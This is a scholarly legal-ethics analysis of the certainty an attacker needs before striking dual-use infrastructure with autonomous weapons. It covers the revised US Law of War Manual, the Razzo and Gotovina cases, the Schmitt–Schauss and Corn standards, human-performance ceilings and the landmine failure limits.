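The United States changed its position in 2023. The 2015 first edition of the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, the manual's reasons were that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to stop separating military objectives from civilians.

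Haque (2017), in *Misdirected*, called the manual's position on doubt "unreasonable and dangerous". His later article illustrates the danger with a coalition strike in Mosul in September 2015, which destroyed the homes of the Razzo family and killed four people. Intelligence reports had indicated that ISIS was using a building next door, and a single road served the whole site. Drones watched the site for a total of 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, and no women or children. Analysts interpreted this as access control at a military site. They saw no weapons, but reasoned that ISIS keeps its weapons out of sight.

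Haque argues that evidence that fits a family home as well as it fits a headquarters does not help an attacker verify a target. The same is true for a classifier that relies on vans and guarded gates, if these are as common at civilian warehouses as at military ones. Haque also sees no sign that further surveillance was unfeasible, since nothing in the coalition's report suggests that fighters were about to escape or that the drones were needed for more urgent tasks. He does not call the strike unlawful, because parts of the report remain secret. He criticized the manual for omitting the duty to verify and replacing the rule of doubt with a test of good faith.

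The July 2023 revision dealt with much of this. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, announced in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the new text recognises a legal duty to presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A new section lists feasible ways to verify a target, including checking how reliable the intelligence is and comparing locations with no-strike lists. It also lists reviewing approved targets to see whether enemy forces still use them, which is especially relevant to dual-use objects.

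Good faith is still central, however. Commanders need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, and they may attack despite some doubt if they have taken feasible precautions. The manual rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof", and whether a judgment is reasonable depends on circumstances such as the available time and the risk to civilians. Van Coller reports that William Boothby, a retired air commodore, criticized the text for referring to "available" information without the word "reasonable". The omission could matter if a commander makes an honest decision based on very little evidence. Even so, the Razzo strike would be harder to defend under the new text, because footage consistent with both civilian and military use hardly "indicates" military use.

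The revised text protects civilians only if people check the targets. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported that the US military had gutted its programme for reducing civilian harm and had killed hundreds of noncombatants since, and that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration. A government that has cut its own capacity to check targets will struggle to argue later that more checking was not feasible.

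### What the attacker could reasonably have believed

International courts have also avoided setting a numerical threshold. In 2019, the court that took over the work of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided the appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs. According to Sari, the judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the object was being used to make an effective contribution to military action, given the attacker's circumstances and the information available at the time.

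The test is partly objective, because a sincere but careless belief fails it. It also protects an attacker who was deceived, since facts discovered later do not count. Michael Schmitt, in Articles of War's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023), cites a similar standard from an expert manual on air and missile warfare. That standard forbids an attack when a reasonable attacker in the same position would hold back because of doubt. However, the Karadžić test comes from a criminal case, in which the prosecution must prove guilt, so it may excuse some attacks that a careful legal adviser would have stopped.

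With an autonomous weapon, the commander must hold the belief, but has no particular substation in mind at activation. The belief is that whatever the weapon strikes will be a military objective. Test results from similar surroundings become part of the information available and are among the best evidence for that belief. If they show that only 34% of flagged substations are military objectives, a commander who has read them cannot reasonably hold it. If the army never tested the weapon in comparable surroundings, the commander has very little basis for it. Error rates therefore matter under this standard too, as evidence of whether the commander's belief was reasonable.

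### The school bus problem

Trumbull shows how precautions can change whether using a weapon is lawful even when its software stays the same. He imagines a drone that circles over a chosen area for a set time, looks for enemy armoured vehicles and dives on the one it finds. In tests, it recognises armoured vehicles 99% of the time but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull considers the risk of hitting a bus full of children unacceptable for the modest gain of destroying one vehicle.

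The commander can reduce the risk by launching the drone at night, when buses are unlikely to be carrying children. The operator can also locate schools and program the drone to stay at least 500 feet away from them, because buses usually spend the night in school car parks. A smaller munition would limit the harm to people near a real armoured vehicle. Trumbull concludes that the operator could then be confident that the drone would not strike civilian objects or cause excessive harm, even without knowing when or where it would attack.

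Suppose an area contains 20 armoured vehicles and 100 school buses, and an army sends enough of these drones to strike everything they flag. With a 10% false positive rate for buses, they would hit about 20 armoured vehicles and 10 buses, so a third of their targets would be civilian. If keeping away from schools leaves only five buses within view, at the same false positive rate they would hit half a bus on average, and about 98% of their targets would be armoured vehicles.

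The three precautions work in different ways. Keeping away from schools prevents strikes on buses. Flying at night mainly makes such a strike less deadly, although an empty school bus is still a civilian object. Using a smaller munition does not reduce misclassification. An army that relied only on the night launch might satisfy proportionality and still strike civilian property it had mistaken for armoured vehicles.

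### Whether the same limits work for fixed infrastructure

Attacking a factory after it closes for the evening would kill fewer workers. A night attack on a power station protects civilians much less, because few people may be working there but the homes and hospitals it supplies still need electricity. Darkness does not make it easier to tell whether either site serves the enemy's army. A smaller warhead might damage one transformer instead of the whole station and so shorten the power cut, but the attacker would still have hit a civilian object if it misjudged the station's use.

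Area limits can be more useful if someone has already done part of the sorting. Maps show the schools near which buses park overnight, and armoured vehicles generally park elsewhere. Civilian and military substations are not separated in this way, but analysts can exclude the coordinates of every substation they have confirmed as civilian. Suppose they exclude 800 of the 950 civilian substations in the invented region, leaving 150 civilian ones and 50 military objectives. When the system with a 10% false positive rate identified a substation as military, it would then be right about 77% of the time, up from 34%. If the weapon's camera could not detect military use at all, the figure would be 25%.

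The improvement comes from the analysts' work on 800 sites. If they examined every site, the weapon would have no choices left to make. Partial exclusion could be useful when the analysts don't have time to finish, but at 77%, nearly one strike in four would still hit a civilian substation, which is hard to describe as reasonable certainty.

In one respect, time limits work better for infrastructure than for armoured vehicles. An enemy tank remains a military objective overnight, whereas a bridge or phone tower may stop being one when circumstances change, as Trumbull notes. A weapon that strikes within minutes of the last check leaves less time for this to happen. In the earlier example of the army that stopped using ten substations, a shorter delay could have prevented much of the fall in accuracy. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require attackers to keep reassessing an objective until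 the attack, even if it is on an approved list. But a short interval cannot correct a mistake made in the last check, such as an analyst wrongly concluding that a substation supplies a barracks.

Infrastructure stays in place, so more checks are feasible than for vehicles, and the attacker must make more of them. Haque's criticism of the Razzo strike, that nothing seemed to prevent the coalition from watching for longer, would apply to many planned attacks on substations. But if a phone tower is relaying orders to troops who are about to advance, waiting a day for better intelligence could defeat the purpose of the strike.

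### What engineers can test

Critics object that a standard of reasonable certainty gives engineers nothing to test against. A human attacker can weigh the evidence case by case, but someone must set an autonomous weapon's threshold before launch, and the law does not supply a value. A contractor or procurement official might then choose one mainly to avoid missing targets.

Commanders also lack a clear standard. Afghanistan regretted the lack of more specific guidance for them when the diplomatic conference adopted the precautions article. After the American revision, the law professor Geoffrey Corn wrote that commanders who must apply a presumption are "entitled to some indication of what is sufficient to rebut" it. Cox reports that the military lawyers he consulted all disliked the change, generally for this reason. The lack of a figure matters more for autonomous weapons, because the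 software applies the same threshold to many targets. An officer who misjudges one warehouse may be excused for an honest error, but an army that sets a threshold knowing that one in every ten targets will be civilian has chosen in advance to accept those errors.

The ICRC answered a version of this objection during the drafting. It said it had chosen flexible wording so that each party could make the rule more precise for its own forces, and that an impracticable rule would not make humanitarian law more credible. Armies already set such requirements. Target selection standards in NATO doctrine specify, for example, how accurately a sensor must locate an object and how recent its data must be. A government could likewise set a minimum share of classifications that a certain weapon must get right in a certain type of area, and engineers could test the weapon against it. That minimum would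 be national policy, and the legal duty would still be to act reasonably.

Defenders of the flexible standard can also point out that a legal limit on false positives would not by itself make a test meaningful, because testers would still need to know where the commander intended to use the weapon. Schmitt and Schauss object to fixed thresholds for the broader reason that the certainty an attacker needs depends on the consequences of a mistake. Trumbull's approach gives engineers other requirements they can test without a legal error rate. They can check whether a drone stays within its boundaries, stops searching on time and lets its operator change both limits. They can also report separate error rates for buses, lorries and ambulances, so that a commander knows which mistakes to guard against.

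These replies show that engineers can work under a legal standard that sets no number if an army translates it into requirements. But a legal reviewer cannot judge from them whether the army's requirements are strict enough. A reviewer can easily reject a system that is correct 34% of the time. The decision is harder when one army accepts 90% and another insists on 99%. If both have made every feasible check, the reviewer cannot determine from the phrase "reasonable certainty" whether to approve the lower figure.

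## The view that the required certainty depends on what is at stake

On this view, an attacker needs stronger evidence when a mistaken strike would do more harm, and may act on weaker evidence when holding fire would give up a large military advantage. A legal reviewer choosing between requiring 90% and 99% certainty could therefore ask how much harm a mistake would do. Destroying a substation that serves a closed factory harms few people, but destroying one that serves a hospital may kill patients.

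The ICRC has endorsed a version of this idea. Its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, lists urgency among the factors that affect how much doubt is acceptable, along with the harm that a wrong decision would probably cause to the attacker's own forces and to protected people and objects. In Just Security, Haque describes the ICRC's position as a sliding scale. The level of doubt that prevents an attack rises with the target's military value and falls with the harm a mistake would do to civilians, so it may range from any doubt at all to grave doubt.

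### Schmitt and Schauss's formula

Schmitt and Schauss express this balance as an inequality. They would allow an attack when:

VDE × PDE > VUH × PUH

VDE is the value of the effect the attacker wants, and PDE is the probability of achieving it. VUH is the value attributed to the harm that civilians or civilian objects would suffer if the attacker had misidentified the target, and PUH is the probability of that harm. Two more equations break down the probabilities:

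PDE = PTI × PKD × NKD

PUH = PTM × PKD

PTI is the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly. PTM is the probability that the supposed military objective is a protected person or object, so PTI and PTM add up to 100%. PKD is the probability that the strike will cause the intended death or damage. PKD can differ between the two equations because a bomb is more likely to destroy an ordinary building than the hardened bunker the attacker mistook it for. NKD measures how closely the damage is connected to the effect the attacker wants.

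For example, suppose an officer is 80% sure that a substation supplies an enemy headquarters. A bomb has a 90% chance of disabling the substation, but the headquarters has a generator, so the officer sets NKD at 0.5. PDE is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, and PUH is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The attack passes if disrupting the headquarters is worth more than half as much as the harm from hitting a civilian substation. If a better generator lowers NKD to 0.1, the strike offers less military advantage, so the disruption has to be worth more than two and a half times the harm, even though the officer is still 80% sure that the substation supplies the headquarters.

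Schmitt and Schauss defend this approach by pointing out that proportionality in law already involves a similar comparison, in which a large military advantage can justify considerable civilian harm. But they call their ideas tentative and do not try to say how much certainty is enough. They also warn against applying the formula mechanically, since nobody can calculate the value of a military effect. A legal reviewer can use the formula to identify which facts should raise or lower the required certainty, but a reasonable commander still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

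### Corn's four tiers of evidence

Corn (2012), in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, proposed a scale of required certainty with fixed steps. Corn adapted it from American constitutional law, which requires police to have more evidence for more serious intrusions. An officer may frisk someone on reasonable suspicion but generally needs probable cause for a full search. In Corn's military version, the standard rises as the type of target becomes less likely to be lawful and a mistake becomes more serious.

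| Proposed target | Standard | What the commander needs |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, facilities or equipment | Reasonable suspicion | Instinct based on experience, supported by some specific facts |
| Property or a place presumed civilian | Probable cause | A fair probability, based on facts, that it is a military objective |
| A person presumed civilian, in an area of active combat | Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not that the person is taking a direct part in hostilities |
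| A person presumed civilian, outside the conflict area | Clear and convincing evidence | Information that clearly excludes other explanations |

An object normally used by civilians falls in the probable cause tier. Corn explains that a fair probability need not exclude other probabilities, so this standard is not enough for attacks on people. An attacker could therefore meet it when the object was more likely to be civilian than military. Corn gives no figure. In the invented region of 1,000 substations, however, an army could argue that a system whose flags were correct 34% of the time had established a fair probability, even though that system fails Norway's test.

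Corn accepts less evidence for objects because mistakes about people usually have graver consequences. This reasoning is doubtful for many dual-use objects. The building near Raqqa that the coalition misjudged was full of displaced families, and an attack on a substation can kill people far away by cutting their power. Corn answers that the commander later considers people inside or nearby when assessing proportionality. But a commander who wrongly believes that a building houses only fighters will probably underestimate civilian deaths in that assessment. Corn's approach also places every civilian building in the same tier, so an empty shed and a crowded school require the same strength of evidence.

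### Haque's minimum and Ferzan's reply

Haque also allows the required certainty to vary, but only above a minimum. The attacker must reasonably believe that the target is military, based on "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence", as Haque writes in Just Security. Schmitt and Schauss explain that the evidence must both point clearly one way and be substantial enough to justify forming any belief. Two uncontradicted anonymous tips about a warehouse might still be too weak.

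Above the minimum, the required certainty depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be. Reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader if the attacker could not feasibly wait for better information. Attacking someone who does minor administrative work for an armed group might require near-certainty.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects to simply balancing military gain against civilian harm. If enough were at stake, that would let soldiers intentionally kill people who were probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. It would also ignore the moral difference between killing an innocent person by wrongly attacking and possibly letting an enemy kill one by wrongly holding fire. Haque considers the wrongful attack worse, so the required certainty rises quickly as the value of the target falls.

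Haque developed this theory for attacks on people but has since applied it to buildings, including the Razzo family's homes in Mosul. Attacking risked destroying two civilian homes and killing at least seven men and perhaps others inside, while waiting risked sparing two buildings that ISIS might have used in the past. The coalition's report did not describe the buildings' military value, and leaving them alone for weeks had caused no notable disadvantage. Haque concluded that the stakes demanded a high level of certainty and that the evidence did not reach even the minimum.

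Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, replied that the minimum should be a preponderance of the evidence, so that the target is more likely than not to be lawful. Ferzan argues that relying on soldiers' beliefs creates conceptual and practical problems. (A standard based on evidence is also easier to apply to a machine, which may have no beliefs.) Above this threshold, Ferzan would give no extra weight to the difference between doing harm and allowing it, because that would count the same consideration twice. Even if there were no double counting, Ferzan thinks the difference deserves little weight, because soldiers owe special duties to one another and a soldier who holds fire may be failing comrades. Where the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, Ferzan would therefore require only slightly more than 50%, while Haque would usually require more.

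### From stakes to a threshold

A simple calculation from decision theory shows how the required certainty could follow from the stakes. It is an illustration, not a rule of law. Suppose that a correct strike gains B, a mistaken strike costs C, and holding fire gains and costs nothing. If p is the probability that the target is a military objective, the expected gain from striking exceeds the expected cost when:

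p × B > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives:

p > C / (B + C)

Schmitt and Schauss's formula reduces to this one if the weapon always destroys what it hits and destroying a military objective always produces the desired effect. If a mistaken strike does as much harm as a correct strike does good, the probability that the object is a military objective must exceed 50%. The threshold rises to 90% if the harm is nine times the good, and to 95% if it is nineteen times. Haque's extra weight on wrongful attacks would increase C. If a wrongful attack counted three times as much as an equally large loss from holding fire, the threshold at equal stakes would rise from 50% to 75%.

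Engineers can turn this threshold into a limit on the false positive rate. For the average flagged object to meet it, the ratio of correct to incorrect flags must be greater than C/B. In the earlier notation (base rate b, share of military objectives found d, false positive rate f), this means:

f < d × b / (1 − b) × B / C

The table gives the limits for a system that finds 99% of the military objectives.

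| Cost of a mistake compared with the gain | Required certainty | Limit where 50% of substations are military | Limit where 5% are | Limit where 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 99% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| 9 times | 90% | 11% | 0.58% | 0.11% |
| 19 times | 95% | 5.2% | 0.27% | 0.05% |

The limit on false positives becomes much stricter as military objectives become rarer. Near the front, where half the substations are military, a false positive rate just under 5.2% is acceptable even if the harm from a mistake is nineteen times the benefit of a correct strike. In the region where 5% are military, the same rate is acceptable only if the harm is no greater than the benefit. In the quiet rear area, where 1% are military, that rate is too high even if the harm and benefit are equal.

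### Why an acceptable average may not be enough

A system could meet one of these limits even if some of its flags are little better than guesses, as long as most are very reliable. The threshold should apply to each strike, so a good average does not justify a strike based on a doubtful flag.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers a system that relies on several indirect signs, none of which is reliable alone, so someone must decide how many are enough. In Wolf's example, a person or object that shows all the signs has a 99% probability of being a lawful target, but only half of the lawful targets show them all. If the army accepts 90% of the signs instead, it will find more targets but also flag more civilians.

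In the invented region, an army using Wolf's strict setting would find 25 of the 50 military substations and wrongly flag an average of 0.25 civilian ones. A looser setting would find 45 and wrongly flag five, so 90% of its flags would be correct. But the looser setting adds 20 military substations and almost five civilian ones, so only about 81% of the additional strikes would be correct. If a mistaken strike does nine times as much harm as a correct strike does good, the five mistakes cancel the entire benefit of the 45 correct strikes. The strict setting would keep about nine-tenths of the benefit of its 25 correct strikes.

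The threshold also leaves out the option of checking again, because it only compares striking with never striking. In Wolf's reading of the duty to verify, a precaution is feasible when its benefits to civilians outweigh its military disadvantages. Suppose an officer is 95% sure that a substation is a military objective, the harm from a mistake would be nine times the gain from a correct strike, and one more check would settle the matter. The strike already passes the 90% threshold. But the expected harm from the 5% chance of a mistake is 0.45 times that gain, so the officer should still check unless the military disadvantage of checking is greater than that. For a substation, the disadvantage of a short delay will often be smaller. Haque goes further for attacks on people and would require soldiers to accept whatever risk is necessary to reach the required certainty, or else hold their fire.

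### Problems with weighing gain against harm

Military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit. Some of the delegates who drafted the proportionality rule in the 1970s objected to comparing what they called incommensurate values. They feared that an attacker could always claim enough military advantage to override the protection of civilians. The conference adopted the rule anyway, and commanders have made such comparisons ever since. But setting a machine's threshold requires a more precise comparison than a commander's judgment that civilian harm would be excessive. If one officer thinks the harm of a mistaken strike is three times the benefit of a correct one, and another thinks it is thirty times, the certainty they require before a strike is 75% and 97% respectively, and their limits on the false positive rate differ by a factor of ten.

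Other critics object to using numbers at all. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) argues that turning context-dependent assessments into numerical thresholds can narrow human judgment and steer commanders towards the machine's choices. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilians may be less protected if armies replace the qualitative judgments the law requires with probabilities.

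These are good reasons not to let a formula make the decision. But Vestner (2024) observes in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that targeting software needs precise parameters where the law leaves room for judgment. An autonomous weapon that relies on a classifier therefore has some cutoff, even if nobody considered the stakes when setting it. A reviewer can run the calculation in reverse to find what ratio of harm to gain would justify the weapon's results. For the system that is correct 84% of the time, total harm and gain balance if the harm from a mistaken strike is about five times the gain from a correct one. For the system that is correct 34% of the time, an army would have to argue that the harm from hitting a civilian substation is only about half the gain from hitting a military one, which would be difficult to defend publicly.

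Schmitt and Schauss's comparison with proportionality has limits too. Proportionality forbids only excessive civilian harm and does not require the military advantage to be greater than the harm. If the same standard applied to uncertainty about targets, attackers would need less certainty than the calculation suggests. For instance, if a mistaken strike did nine times as much harm as a correct strike gained in advantage, and expected harm were excessive only when it was more than three times the expected advantage, attackers would need 75% certainty instead of 90%.

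More importantly, proportionality weighs only incidental harm against military advantage, and distinction allows no such weighing. Defenders of the balance can point out that the law must tolerate some risk of error because some is unavoidable, but it does not follow that the law should tolerate more risk when the target is more valuable.

The formula also omits the civilian harm that a correct strike on a dual-use object typically causes. A correct strike on a power station, for example, cuts off the homes the station serves. VUH covers only the harm from misidentifying a target, and Schmitt and Schauss deal with harm from a correct strike separately, under proportionality. Suppose the military gain is 10, the harm from the power cut after a correct strike is 5, and the harm from a mistaken strike is 10. Ignoring the power cut gives a threshold of 50%. Including it reduces the net gain from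 a correct strike to 5 and raises the threshold to 67%.

A pure balance gives its most troubling results when the target is very valuable. Suppose an army about to launch an offensive judges the benefit of disabling a military substation to be nine times the harm of hitting a civilian one. The threshold would then be only 10% certainty. In the region where 5% of substations are military, a system could wrongly flag almost 47% of the civilian ones and still meet that threshold on average. It would hit about nine civilian substations for every military one. Schmitt and Schauss accept that a highly valuable target may justify an attack despite a significant likelihood of misidentification, although they do not say that 10% certainty would be enough.

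A minimum like Haque's or Ferzan's prevents this result. If the required certainty can never fall below 50%, the limit on the false positive rate in that region cannot rise above 5.2%, however valuable the targets are. A minimum also fits the rule of doubt better, since a presumption of civilian use means little if a 10% chance of military use can overcome it. For autonomous weapons, the best version of this view would therefore let high stakes for civilians raise the required certainty but not let military value lower it below the minimum.

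Even with a minimum, one cutoff may not suit every object a weapon might find. If the harm from a mistaken strike on a substation that supplies a closed factory would be twice the gain from a correct one, the threshold is 67%. If the substation supplies a hospital, the harm might be thirty times the gain, which would raise the threshold to 97%. The user must set the cutoff before knowing which substation the weapon will strike, so the user could set it for the most harmful possible mistake or exclude the substations that supply hospitals. The gain from each strike may also change during the operation. Schmitt and Schauss note that disrupting enemy communications is worth less when the enemy has backup systems, and the same could be true of destroying one of several substations that supply the same headquarters.

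An autonomous weapon would usually apply the threshold to its own confidence score, which may differ from its actual chance of being right. Even a score that was accurate in tests can become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose engineers test a system on equal numbers of military and civilian substations and find that 95% of those it scores at 95% are military. Military substations with this score then outnumber civilian ones by 19 to 1. In the region where 5% of substations are military, civilian substations outnumber military ones by 19 to 1. If the substations otherwise look the same as those in the test, the two ratios cancel out, and a substation with a 95% score has only a 50% chance of being military. In the quiet rear area, the chance is about 16%. A commander who set the cutoff at 95% because a mistaken strike would do nineteen times as much harm as a correct one would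 do good could therefore authorise strikes with an even chance, or worse, of hitting a civilian substation.

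## The view that the error rate must stay below a ceiling

On this view, an army may let an autonomous weapon select dual-use objects as targets only if its measured error rate stays below a limit. The weapon's confidence scores can be misleading, but testers can measure its error rate by trying it on objects whose status they already know. Supporters disagree about how to set the limit. Some would require the weapon to do at least as well as the people it replaces. Others would agree on a threshold in advance, much as governments once did for the share of landmines that may fail to self-destruct.

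### Human performance as the ceiling

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller is a leading defender of comparing machines with people. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics measure machines against an idealised soldier who sees accurately and stays calm, and that no such soldier exists. For example, if people mistake a feigned surrender for a real one as often as machines do, the mistake is no argument against machines. He adds that applying the principle of distinction often depends on visible facts, such as a uniform or raised hands, which a machine can recognise without inferring anyone's mental state.

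Heller would replace human control during an attack with "meaningful human certification" before it, a phrase from the engineer M.L. Cummings. People would first choose a lawful target or class of targets, then establish that the weapon can complete the mission "at least as well as human soldiers". The soldiers' error rate on the same mission therefore becomes the ceiling. Heller prefers certification because it gives people time to think. People who supervise a weapon in battle tend to accept its choices uncritically, and more so as it becomes more accurate. Reminding them that it can fail may make them reject good information instead.

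Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* applies the comparison to a civilian truck loaded with building supplies in an area where enemy forces operate. To spare it, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle rather than a gun emplacement, a truck rather than a tank, and civilian rather than military. The last step, which is the one that matters for dual-use objects, is to work out that the truck carries building supplies for civilian infrastructure, since a load of ammunition would make it a military objective by use.

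Trabucco and Heller expect machines eventually to outperform soldiers in at least some situations. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear make people worse at identifying targets, and gunners tend to mistake an unknown vehicle for an enemy one. However, their evidence for machines concerns sharper sensors and recognizing objects such as weapons, and doesn't show how a machine would tell whether a tarpaulin covers cement or shells.

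They also acknowledge that nobody has systematically compared machines with soldiers. They propose that researchers take each rule of the law of war, list the mental tasks it requires, measure how well machines and soldiers perform them, and estimate how far each could improve. The results would show whether machines or soldiers do better in a given situation. Until then, nobody knows what error rate a ceiling set at human performance would allow.

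For situations that machines cannot handle, Trabucco and Heller endorse the simple fix of letting them select only categories that are "without question, targetable". For substations, this gives almost the same result as the ICRC's exclusion, because a substation's status is nearly always open to question.

Matching human performance may also not be enough. Article 57 requires attackers to choose means that minimise incidental civilian harm, and Trabucco and Heller conclude that a state with autonomous weapons must use them where they comply with the law better than soldiers do. By the same reasoning, the state must use people where they do better, even if the machine has passed certification.

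### Wood's argument about distinction

Nathan Wood, a philosopher who works on military technology, compares autonomous weapons with the other weapons available. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), he argues that the rule of distinction governs attacks, and that critics misread it as a test that a weapon must pass. The same weapon may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. A rifle cannot distinguish between soldiers and civilians either, so the person who fires it has to.

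Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and a busy office building next door. The centre is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a bomb that will kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The attacker expects the drone to shoot three to five civilians by mistake. Wood argues that using the drone would not violate distinction, because the attacker directs it at a military objective, as with the bomb, and that choosing the bomb would be illegal because the drone would kill fewer civilians.

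The drone is clearly the better choice here, but the example has two features that many attacks on infrastructure lack. The attacker has already established that the building is a military objective, and the civilians whom the drone misidentifies would have died in a lawful bombing anyway. A similar choice could arise at a fuel depot, if bombing the army's fuel tank would also burn five civilian tanks and a drone would destroy the army's tank and only one civilian tank by mistake. But a weapon that roams a region and destroys a civilian substation 20 kilometres from the nearest military objective causes harm that no lawful strike would have caused.

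Wood extends the argument to weapons that search an area. Some anti-tank weapons may strike construction vehicles, and Wood thinks their use can still be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available and the risk to civilians is not excessive. This in effect treats a misclassified bulldozer as incidental damage. Critics can object that incidental damage normally means harm to things near a target, but here the weapon selected the bulldozer itself. Wood replies that only the person who launches the weapon attacks, because a weapon is not an agent, and that this person is attacking the armour.

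Without a limit, this answer would mean that the principle of distinction prohibited very little. An army could send a weapon into the region where 19 of every 20 strikes hit civilian substations and say that it was attacking the twentieth. Only the rules on proportionality and precautions could then prohibit the attack. Wood accepts, however, that some deployments would be indiscriminate. The test is whether a system is "predictable enough for a particular mission", which does not specify how predictable it must be.

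### Which humans, and in what conditions

The human errors that Trabucco and Heller describe are mostly made by tired or frightened people who must decide quickly. But officers who plan an attack on a substation often have days to study it and several sources of intelligence. Heller's case for certification depends on the advantages of slow, deliberate thinking, which these planners also have. A machine that outperforms an exhausted tank gunner could therefore be much worse than the officers who would otherwise plan the attack. The record of past strikes only partly shows how often such planners are wrong.

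A human baseline can also include negligence. Suppose one in ten of an army's strikes on infrastructure hits a civilian object, and half of those mistakes happen because analysts skip checks they could have made. A machine that matched the army would err 10% of the time, but careful analysts would err only about 5% of the time. The better ceiling is 5%, since the law requires everyone to make the feasible checks.

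The machine and the people it is compared with must also face the same mix of objects. Suppose analysts work near the front, where half the substations are military objectives. They find 99% of those and wrongly flag 11% of the civilian ones, so 90% of their targets are lawful. A machine works in a region where only 5% of substations are military objectives. It wrongly flags only 1% of the civilian ones, and 84% of its targets are lawful. The analysts' percentage is higher only because military objectives are more common where they work. If they worked in the machine's region with the same error rates, only 32% of their targets would be lawful.

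### One flaw repeated across many strikes

Two attackers can have the same expected error rate but pose very different risks. If an army carries out 1,000 strikes and its officers make independent mistakes in 5% of them, about 50 strikes will hit civilian objects, and the total will almost always be between 30 and 70. Suppose instead that a machine carries out the strikes, with a 90% chance that it makes no mistakes and a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes half its strikes wrong. The expected number of mistakes is again 50, but the actual number will be either zero or about 500.

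Such a flaw could appear when clinics receive a new generator that looks like an army model, or when an enemy learns which feature the machine relies on and imitates it at civilian sites. A ceiling on the average error rate doesn't account for this, so a government worried about a disaster on that scale might also limit the number of strikes a weapon can make before someone checks the results.

Human errors are not fully independent either, because analysts share training, databases and assumptions. The analysts in the Razzo case reasoned that ISIS keeps its weapons out of sight, and anyone who had learned the same rule could have made the same mistake elsewhere. One advantage of software is that engineers can correct a known fault in every copy. If an army investigated the first 20 strikes before allowing more, a flaw that gave each strike an even chance of being wrong would go undetected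 only about once in a million times. But the investigators would have to find out what each destroyed substation had been used for, and a photograph of the wreckage may not show that.

### Failure limits for landmines

The law of war contains at least one numerical ceiling on the failure of a weapon that operates without further human intervention. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of a UN treaty on conventional weapons, regulates mines and booby-traps. Its Technical Annex requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or fired from artillery to be built so that at most 10% of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it, for instance when its battery runs out. After 120 days, at most one activated mine in 1,000 may still work.

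If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, the limits allow up to 1,000 to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, but only ten may still work after 120 days. Mines that just meet the first limit therefore need a back-up that disables about 99% of those that remain. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines laid by hand outside marked and guarded areas. Governments could postpone compliance for older mines for up to nine years. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires an "effective" mechanism only "to the extent feasible" and gives no figure.

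This precedent shows that states can agree on a failure rate above zero for a weapon that may kill civilians. But a mine that meets the limits can still be used unlawfully, because the user must also obey the ordinary rules on attacks. Many governments also came to think the tolerance was too generous. By the time Trabucco and Heller wrote, more than 160 states had joined a later treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

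### The 200-metre margin in the *Gotovina* case

In August 1995, the Croatian army shelled Knin and three other towns. The trial chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) later tried to use a numerical margin to decide whether the army had aimed at military objectives or fired at the towns indiscriminately. It assumed that any shell landing within 200 metres of a lawful target had been aimed at that target, and treated impacts farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. Largely on this basis, it found the shelling unlawful and convicted General Ante Gotovina.

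The ICTY's appeal judgment (2012) summarises the evidence on accuracy. A Dutch artillery expert said that when a comparable gun fired from 14.5 kilometres, factors internal to the gun could shift the impact by up to 55 metres in range, and wind, air temperature and other external factors could each shift it by a further 18 to 60 metres. The Croatian artillery chief estimated an error of 70 to 75 metres in distance for a gun 26 kilometres away. A Canadian officer who had served in Knin said that landing within 400 metres with the first shot would be acceptable, and none of the three proposed 200 metres.

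All the appeal judges agreed that the trial chamber had erred in deriving the margin, according to the ICTY's oral summary. The trial chamber had not explained the figure or linked it to any evidence. It had also applied the same margin to all four towns, although their distances from the guns differed by up to eight kilometres and the expert had said errors grow with distance.

The prosecution argued that the 200-metre margin was generous to Gotovina and that some shells had landed 700 or 800 metres from any identified target. By three votes to two, the ICTY judges held that without a reliable margin they could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target, including vehicles moving through Knin, and they acquitted him. In a footnote, they said they were not deciding whether weapons with particular ranges of error would be lawful in particular contexts. The case therefore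 doesn't establish 200 metres, or any other distance, as a tolerable error for weapons.

### What carries over to judgments about use

The mine limits concern mechanisms that fail, and the margin in *Gotovina* concerns shells that land away from where the gunner aimed. Neither covers misclassifying an object's use, where the weapon hits exactly what it selected.

| | Scattered mines | Artillery shells | Judgments about use |
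|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The mine stays live too long | The shell misses its aim point | The weapon hits the object it selected, which is civilian |
| What the error rate depends on | Mainly design and manufacture | The gun, distance and weather | Available clues, the base rate and the enemy's behaviour |
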